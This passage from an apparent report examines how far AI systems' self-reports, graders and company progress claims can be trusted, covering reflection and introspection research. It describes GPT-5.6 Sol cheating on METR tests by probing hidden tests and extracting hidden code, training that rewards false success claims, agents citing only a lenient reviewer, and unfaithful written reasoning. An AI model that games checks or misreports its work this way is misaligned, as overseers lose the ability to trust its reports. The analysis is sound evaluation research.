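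### The system's own word

Suppose a system claims success on 98 per cent of the tasks it solves and on 80 per cent of the tasks it doesn't. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the claim is in the two cases, is 98 to 80, or 1.225. A reader who gave the system a 50 per cent chance of solving a task should raise that estimate only to 55 per cent after seeing the claim. Suppose an outside check passes 90 per cent of solved tasks and 5 per cent of unsolved ones. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so a pass should raise the same estimate to 95 per cent.

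These numbers are only illustrative, but they have some less obvious consequences.

| Evidence | If solved | If unsolved | Ratio | A 50% estimate becomes | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system claims success | 98% | 80% | 1.225 | 55% | 12% |
| The system admits failure | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| The outside check passes | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% |

This system's reports of failure are much stronger evidence than its claims of success, because it almost never reports failure when it has succeeded. The last column covers hard tasks, on which most attempts fail. Even a good outside check misses some failures, and on these tasks there are so many failures that about one in three of the attempts it passes actually failed.

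The calculation doesn't depend on why the system makes false claims. It may have misjudged its work, or it may have learned from its training text that reports like this usually claim success.

Real systems seem to have trouble telling their successes from their failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the leading models they tested on standard benchmarks had become more accurate but were still poor at recognising which tasks they had got right.

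The same paper also compares agents' accounts with expert verdicts in more detail. Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives has shifted away from the data it was built for. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

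Most of what the agents reported about their experiments was accurate. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. Subagents, which worked on parts of the job, misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five errors before the final draft.

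The agents' conclusions were much less reliable. After several methods of detecting shifted data had failed, one agent argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real but far too limited to support the conclusion. Double-checking the subagents' results would not have caught this mistake, because each result could be correct even if the answer to the research question was wrong.

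### When the system can beat the check

Passing the outside check in the example is strong evidence of a solution because unsolved tasks rarely pass. If the system finds a way to make 60 per cent of its unsolved tasks pass, the ratio falls from 18 to 1.5, and a pass raises a 50 per cent estimate that a task is solved to only 60 per cent.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into some of its intermediate submissions that revealed information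 about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

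METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best of the three methods for deciding what Sol has achieved, since Sol didn't do the required work when it cheated. But this may underestimate its ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. All three methods count cheating that METR didn't detect as success.

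METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. In terms of the formula, METR's own test was too weak to change its prior odds much. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

It might seem reassuring if a later model cheated less. METR warns that the model might instead have learned to evade detection.

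### A model as the judge

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so developers often use one model to grade another's work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had access to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. This subagent never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human experts, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

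This doesn't show that the reviewer can recognise good research. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts. To work out the reviewer's likelihood ratio, somebody would also have to test how often it rejects good papers.

The agents could also send their drafts to three outside review tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other tools were much more critical. A favourable grade is therefore weaker evidence if the system can collect several grades and emphasise the best one.

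A poor grader can do more damage during training, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader reads the model's report but cannot check the work, training rewards whatever makes the report convincing.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. The grader approves 90 per cent of reports that claim success, whether or not the claim is true, and 30 per cent of reports that admit failure.

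| Tasks solved | What the model reports | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Admits its 60 failures | 54 |
| 50 | Admits its 50 failures | 60 |
| 40 | Claims success on all 100 | 90 |
| 50 | Claims success on all 100 | 90 |

An honest model gets six more approvals if it learns to solve ten more tasks, but 36 more if it learns to claim success every time, without solving anything new. Once it claims success on everything, solving more tasks brings no extra approvals, and its claims carry no information because their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens the reports that scored well.

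In this example, the model does better by making false claims than by admitting failure because the grader approves false claims more often. If the grader approved only 20 per cent of false claims, the model would do better to admit its failures. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by using graders that run the code or open the files, and by giving some credit for honest admissions. But a model can learn to exploit automatic tests too, as Sol's behaviour shows, so developers also need checks that are not used in training.

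### Companies that grade their own progress

A developer can mislead people without making a false statement by choosing which results to announce. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a company that submits many AI-written papers to conferences and mentions only the ones that get in. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a company that submits 20 papers has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

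Companies can avoid some of this by publishing the same measurement regularly. Anthropic proposed one in September 2026, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale starts at AL0, with no AI involvement, and the top three levels are:

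- **AL3, collaborates:** AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, leads:** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI can identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level, and no measured area had reached full autonomy.

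"Leads" is a generous word for AL4. Leading a project usually means deciding what it should do, but at AL4 a human still supplies the prompt and supervises the work.

The ratings have a weakness too, because Anthropic used its own models to produce them from internal records such as Slack messages. A confident summary of a finished task may not show whether the result was any good, and Claude may have written some of those summaries. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

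The rise is harder to dismiss than the 26 per cent figure. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, its raters wrongly promoted less than 5 per cent of work to AL4 in February, because otherwise the February figure would have been higher. Errors could explain the whole rise only if the raters became much less accurate in six months. That could happen if Claude began writing more of the records or describing its work more confidently, but a real change in how Anthropic works seems more likely.

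A real change of this kind doesn't necessarily mean Claude became much more capable. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks, none led by AI, and its staff then give an AI 35 small jobs that nobody previously had time for. If each task counts equally, the AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, without having taken over any of the original work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a different kind of claim on 6 September when it announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

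This description is clearer than most on OpenAI's earlier five-stage ladder, but it doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed. An intern that completed only one such task in ten could meet the definition as worded, though it would be much less useful than one that completed nine.

OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, on tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the rates. Suppose the classifier labels 60 tasks as successes, 20 as failures and 20 as uncertain. Excluding the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 75 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, even if all the success and failure labels are correct.

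More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction. But the need for intervention makes "intern" a better description than "researcher", especially as the definition includes tasks that would take several days and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

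Some of OpenAI's other measures reflect effort more than results. Its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but an agent can spend a day doing something useless. Researchers also now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This is a better sign, because researchers whose experiments had broken would have little reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions have not moved to another human-run channel. This is fairly good evidence that agents can fix research software, but weaker evidence that they can complete a research task lasting several days.

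### What outsiders found

Kirgis and colleagues found much the same strength in their two research projects. Their agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

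The agents failed at deciding what to do when an idea didn't work. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When the AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims, and never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers.

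Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether their harness had caused the failures. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but most of the other failures recurred. It also failed to make a novel contribution.

These results don't refute either company's claim. OpenAI said its system could do well-defined tasks under direction, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open-ended questions and left them largely alone. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they acknowledge that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But two outright rejections are good evidence against the broader claim that these agents could replace a researcher.

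METR later examined the broader question of whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. But it cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier work, which is roughly what Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled with.

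Other people can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

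METR's conclusion is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the redacted material and was willing to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

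### Answers that carry their own check

Some claims can be checked without trusting whoever makes them. If a system claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check. It doesn't matter whether the system is usually right, how confident it sounds or whether its maker has a financial interest in the claim.

A formally verified theorem works in a similar way. A human or machine writes the proof in a computer-readable language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The checker rejects a proof with a gap, even if the gap would escape a human reader. False proofs very rarely pass a well-tested checker, so a pass has a very high likelihood ratio. Training a model on the checker's results also avoids most of the problems with a lenient grader, because a confident tone has no effect on whether a proof passes.

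The checker confirms only the statement it was given, which may not be the one people care about. For example, one can formally prove that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 2. Other errors in translating a problem into formal language are harder to spot. In Lean, a popular proof language, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that relies on this rule may be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not every line of the proof. They also have to check that the author has not added an unjustified axiom or used Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps.

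Even a perfect proof of the right statement gives little information about how the system found it. One model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and another formalised it. A flawless check would establish the theorem, but not how much people had helped, how many other problems the first model had tried and failed to solve, or whether either model could have chosen a problem worth solving.

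## Does written self-reflection show that a system is reflecting?

The second level of the invented ladder requires a system to reflect, or examine its own reasoning or output. The evidence is usually text the system has written. For example, when a model working through a sum writes "Wait, that can't be right", a reader who has often had that thought naturally assumes that the model is having it too.

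The argument from simulation gives a reason to doubt this:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of reflective language.
2. Training makes a language model likely to write what a person would write in the same place.
3. So a model can write reflective language whether or not it is checking anything.
4. So reflective language alone is weak evidence that a model is checking anything.

The last step needs a further premise, that models write reflective phrases nearly as often when they aren't checking as when they are (a likelihood ratio near 1). Experiments can test that. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models never reflect.

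### ELIZA and the gaming problem

ELIZA, the chatbot used as a baseline in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, is an early example of a program whose words suggested a process it wasn't carrying out. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords, swapping "my" for "your" and turning the user's statement into a question. Someone who typed "I am worried about my exam" might get "How long have you been worried about your exam?" Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who knew he had written the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

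A programmer could add a rule that makes ELIZA print "Let me think about that again" before every third reply. Anyone who read the rules would know that ELIZA hadn't thought about anything. The example shows that reflective words can appear without reflection, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a modern language model, because nobody can read such a model's rules in the same way.

In *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience* (carried in full by YFile, 2023), the philosophers Andrews and Birch describe a similar weakness in evidence that an AI has feelings, which they call the gaming problem. A system games a marker when it uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that people find persuasive, and it can do this without intending to deceive. They give the example of a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps to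 train doctors by converting pressure into a pained expression. The robot's grimace is no evidence that it feels pain, although a grimace is good evidence of pain in a person. Birch explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that animals don't raise the same worry, because nobody has to wonder whether a mouse knows what humans find persuasive.

Andrews and Birch conclude that we need markers a system cannot game, probably deep features of how it computes. Reflection may be easier to test than feeling, because it is supposed to catch mistakes, and we can count the mistakes a system corrects even if it is only faking reflection.

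### Asking a model to check its work

In 2023, asking a model to review its own reasoning usually made its answers worse, although it should improve them if the model can examine that reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) asked models a question, told them to review their answers for problems, then asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

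| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Earlier researchers reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop. The model never reviewed a correct answer, so it could not replace one with a wrong answer. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced every wrong answer with a random choice from the other four would have gained about six points without reflecting.

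These results predate reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Training rewards these models when their final answer is correct, so it no longer favours only what a person would write. This weakens the argument's second premise. If writing "wait" led to more correct answers, training would make the word more common.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence for this comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how they trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it examples of good reasoning. They started with a base model, which had learned mainly to continue text, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its written working grew much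 longer.

During training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Partway through one equation it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then started going through the steps again. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had taught itself to rethink.

But the phrases appeared before this training began. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to the same base model and found "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases in its answers. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\*" and then wrote that it was overthinking. Llama models tended to write "think again", while Qwen models tended to use phrases such as "double-check", and Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training text. These findings support the first three steps of the argument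 from simulation.

This kind of training reinforces things a model already sometimes writes, so even a useful habit would have to appear in the base model first. Finding the phrases there therefore doesn't show that they are useless in the finished model.

The growth in length is weaker evidence of reflection than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that the training method spread the penalty for a wrong answer over its whole length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its words is penalised a tenth as much. The method therefore favours longer wrong answers, even if the extra text contains no checking.

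Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's answers were better when it reflected. They collected 100 responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. We would expect roughly this result if reflection made no difference, although an average over all the questions could still hide a small benefit.

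A model can also correct itself without using the phrases associated with reflection. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never announced an "aha moment". Someone who searched its working for those words would have missed the self-correction.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, keep writing, and then reach an answer again. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what reflection does, using 3,427 attempts at maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. The study used another model to find every answer in each attempt, and counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

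More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total, depending on the model, but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because a model that checks a correct answer should leave it unchanged. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 problems out of 100 and its final answer is right on 83. A perfect checker would have changed only the 20 wrong answers, and the model corrected at least three of those, or 15 per cent. That would be a low rate, but better than GPT-4's result in 2023, when checking lowered the score. The method also misses any mistake that a model fixes before it reaches its first answer.

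Kang and colleagues found that reflective text was useful as training material, even though it hardly worked as a check. They trained two smaller models on worked solutions, cutting the solutions off after the first answer in one version and after the sixth in another. Training on the longer solutions raised scores by about 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later reflection.

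d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in the middle of an attempt. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, then used GPT-4o to label more than a million attempts. The smallest model got 2.6 per cent of answers right when it changed approach and 16.4 per cent when it didn't.

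Much of that gap arises because the model changed approach most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved anyway. On maths alone the figures were 14 and 33 per cent, and comparing attempts at the same problem narrowed the gap to about 8 percentage points. Even that gap may not mean that changing approach does harm, because a model has more reason to try something else when an attempt is already going badly.

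An experiment avoids this problem, because the researcher decides when the model reconsiders. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the smallest model again with an added instruction to reconsider, its maths score rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers but got 23,500 wrong that it had first got right. This is the opposite of the 2023 result, and fairly good evidence that reconsidering can help. But to attribute the gain to the reconsidering itself, we would also need to know how the model scores on a second run with a neutral instruction.

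The kind of reflection may matter as well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, distinguish checking a result from working out why it went wrong or changing strategy. They found that models' usual double-checks after an answer were mostly of the first, shallow kind. When they prompted a model for richer reflection, it fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had previously failed. This is encouraging, but all 62 cases started with wrong answers, so the test could not show whether richer reflection also makes right answers wrong. Some of the 62 would probably also have been fixed by any second attempt.

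### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, just as a student who copies an answer can write out convincing working afterwards. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they have several ways to detect reasoning that doesn't.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2024 paper on how models recover from errors, describes two earlier studies of written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added superficial cues to an answer in the prompt, and models followed the cues but wrote reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer didn't depend entirely on the text. But a model that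 ignores an inserted mistake may have noticed and corrected it without saying so, so the same result can be evidence both that the text leaves out some of the model's reasoning and that the model can check its work.

Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. If a model answers yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument didn't come from comparing the rivers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but "still not entirely faithful". *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published the same year, reached the conclusion in its title by planting hints.

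*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and describes another comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only one type of hint, and all three models are more than eighteen months old, so it is weak evidence about Astra or its current rivals.

A 2025 METR post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), argues that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. One reason is that some problems take too many steps for a model to solve without writing them down. A model can omit the hint that made it choose option C, but it would struggle to omit the working for a long calculation it couldn't otherwise finish.

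### Judging by the repair

Defenders of these models can reply that we judge whether people reflect by their behaviour too. If a colleague says "hang on", rechecks the accounts and finds a missing invoice, we say that she reflected on her work. On this view, a system that reliably finds and fixes its own mistakes is reflecting in the sense that matters, whatever is happening inside it.

This reply is mostly right, but it supports judging a system by the mistakes it fixes, and gives no reason to put more weight on what the system writes about them. We already judge people this way. Students who are graded on reflective journals soon learn to write about how much their failures taught them, so a sensible teacher waits to see whether they make the same mistakes again.

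However, a student who does a sum three times and takes the most common answer will get rid of some errors without finding any of them. Her marks improve because she did more work, not because she saw what was wrong with her first attempt. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs the right answer, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to credit a system with reflection.

Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of a ChatGPT model with a simple vote on school maths problems. Debate raised accuracy from 76.7 to 83.0 per cent and used nine responses per problem. Choosing the most common answer from nine separate responses scored 88.2 per cent, so the improvement from debate was not good evidence that the copies were criticising each other's answers productively.

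### Taking the reflection away

The level "reflects on its reasoning" could therefore be defined as "corrects more of its own mistakes than it would with the same amount of computation but no reflection". To test this, a researcher could stop a model at its first answer to each of 1,000 problems, then have it continue from that answer in several ways. The numbers here are invented.

| What follows the first answer | Wrong answers repaired (of 300) | Right answers spoiled (of 700) | Final number right |
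|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| The model's own reflection | 90 | 20 | 770 |
| The same reflection with its sentences shuffled | 30 | 20 | 710 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 15 | 15 | 700 |
| Fresh attempts and a vote, with equal computing | 75 | 15 | 760 |

Reflection adds 70 right answers while filler adds none, so the gain doesn't come from length alone. Shuffling the reflection removes most of the gain, which suggests that the order of the argument matters, although shuffled text is so unlike normal writing that it may itself reduce the number of right answers.

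The vote is the hardest baseline for reflection to beat, because it gets 60 of the 70 extra correct answers without looking at the first attempt. The remaining 10 could easily be luck. If there were 100 problems that only one of the two methods got right, the probability of a gap of at least 10 by chance alone would be more than one in three. If the vote had scored only 715, the researcher would have strong evidence that the model gained something from examining its own work.

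Some experiments remove part of the written reflection. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevents models from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that mild suppression of "wait" shortened the output without significantly reducing performance. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) cites studies that link "wait" with better results, but such a link can exist even if removing the word does no harm.

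Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are little evidence of how much written reasoning helps a current model. In the harness that gave its best score, Astra did almost as well with its reasoning setting at "none", so there was almost no room for reasoning to improve the score.

Removing text can't completely rule out reflection. A model barred from writing "wait" can write "but" instead, or check its work internally, as a person does sums in her head. If its score stays the same, the researcher learns that the words were unnecessary, but not whether the model checks its work.

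An evaluator can test whether a phrase like "wait, that's wrong" indicates that a model has found an error by planting errors herself. Suppose she changes one step in 100 correct solutions, leaves another 100 unchanged, and asks the model to continue each of them. If the model writes the phrase in 80 of the altered solutions and 75 of the unaltered ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so the phrase is almost no evidence that it has found an error. If the second number is 10 instead of 75, the ratio is 8. The argument from simulation would then fail for that model on that kind of problem, because the phrase would be evidence of a found error even though the model learned it from people.

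## Can a model report its own internal states accurately?

When a model writes "wait, that's wrong" about a sum, an evaluator can check the sum. Statements a model makes about itself are harder to check. For example, a chatbot may write that it is unsure of an answer, that it chose a word on purpose, or that it was thinking about bread. Whether these statements are true depends on what happened inside the network, which someone reading the conversation can't see.

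People report their internal states by introspection. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, the philosophers' term for a way of knowing your own mental states that differs from how anyone else knows them. A language model can produce similar reports by imitating its training text, whether or not it has any such access.

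### What makes a report introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report about itself:

1. **Accuracy.** The report must be true. Models often fail here, for instance by claiming knowledge they don't have.
2. **Grounding.** The report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) is right, but only because its training included that fact.
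3. **Internality.** The influence must not pass through the model's own output. If a model has just written six sentences about volcanoes, anyone can see that it is preoccupied with volcanoes.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as a state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" simply because that word has become likely.

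Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, admits that his experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" conception of introspection that requires only an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report, roughly Lindsey's first two conditions. One of their examples concerns temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. They asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. A correct answer would count as introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

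Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example about body temperature. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly reports that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he learned about it from the thermometer, just as the experimenter did. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses no more computation.

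They also repeated the elephant test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and none of them beat chance.

This is good evidence against the elephant example, but temperature is a poor state to test because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. A model can infer the setting only from the words that come out, so it could fail even with excellent access to its own network.

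The stricter definition is more useful for evaluators, and Lindsey also prefers it. If a second model could answer just as well from the transcript, there is no point in asking the first model about itself.

### How well people do

People are worse at introspection than they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

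Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a theory of what usually causes such behaviour. An outsider with the same theory would give the same explanation, so the shoppers' reports would also fail Song and colleagues' test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that people who seem to be inspecting their memories may be relying on shallow cues, such as how familiar something feels.

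People can be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings and still know when they are hungry. Similarly, a model that invents a reason for one choice may still have access to some other internal state. But human mistakes are not evidence that a model's reports are accurate. A fair test takes one kind of report at a time and checks whether it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

### Planting a thought

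To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is. Lindsey therefore created the state himself, with a method called concept injection. The method changes a network's activations, which are the numbers that each layer calculates as it processes text.

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for bread, called a concept vector.
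3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
4. Add the concept vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its reply.
5. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The fourth step is ordinary addition:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the concept vector and α for the injection strength. If α is too low, the model reports nothing. If it is too high, the model may stray from the question or produce garbled text.

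Lindsey credited the model only if it coherently reported an injected thought and then named the right concept. The order matters for the internality condition because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason can infer from its own text that something odd is going on.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and it reported none in 100 trials without an injection. If its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in those 100 trials. We can therefore put the likelihood ratio of a correct report at about 7 or more (20 divided by 3), which is much higher than the usual ratio for the reflective phrases. A denial is almost worthless as evidence, because the model also failed on about 80 per cent of trials with an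 injection.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. The model might also report detecting a thought only because doing so lets it mention the word the injection pushed it towards. So he told the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections.

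Explaining the experiment to the model seems to have helped it a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

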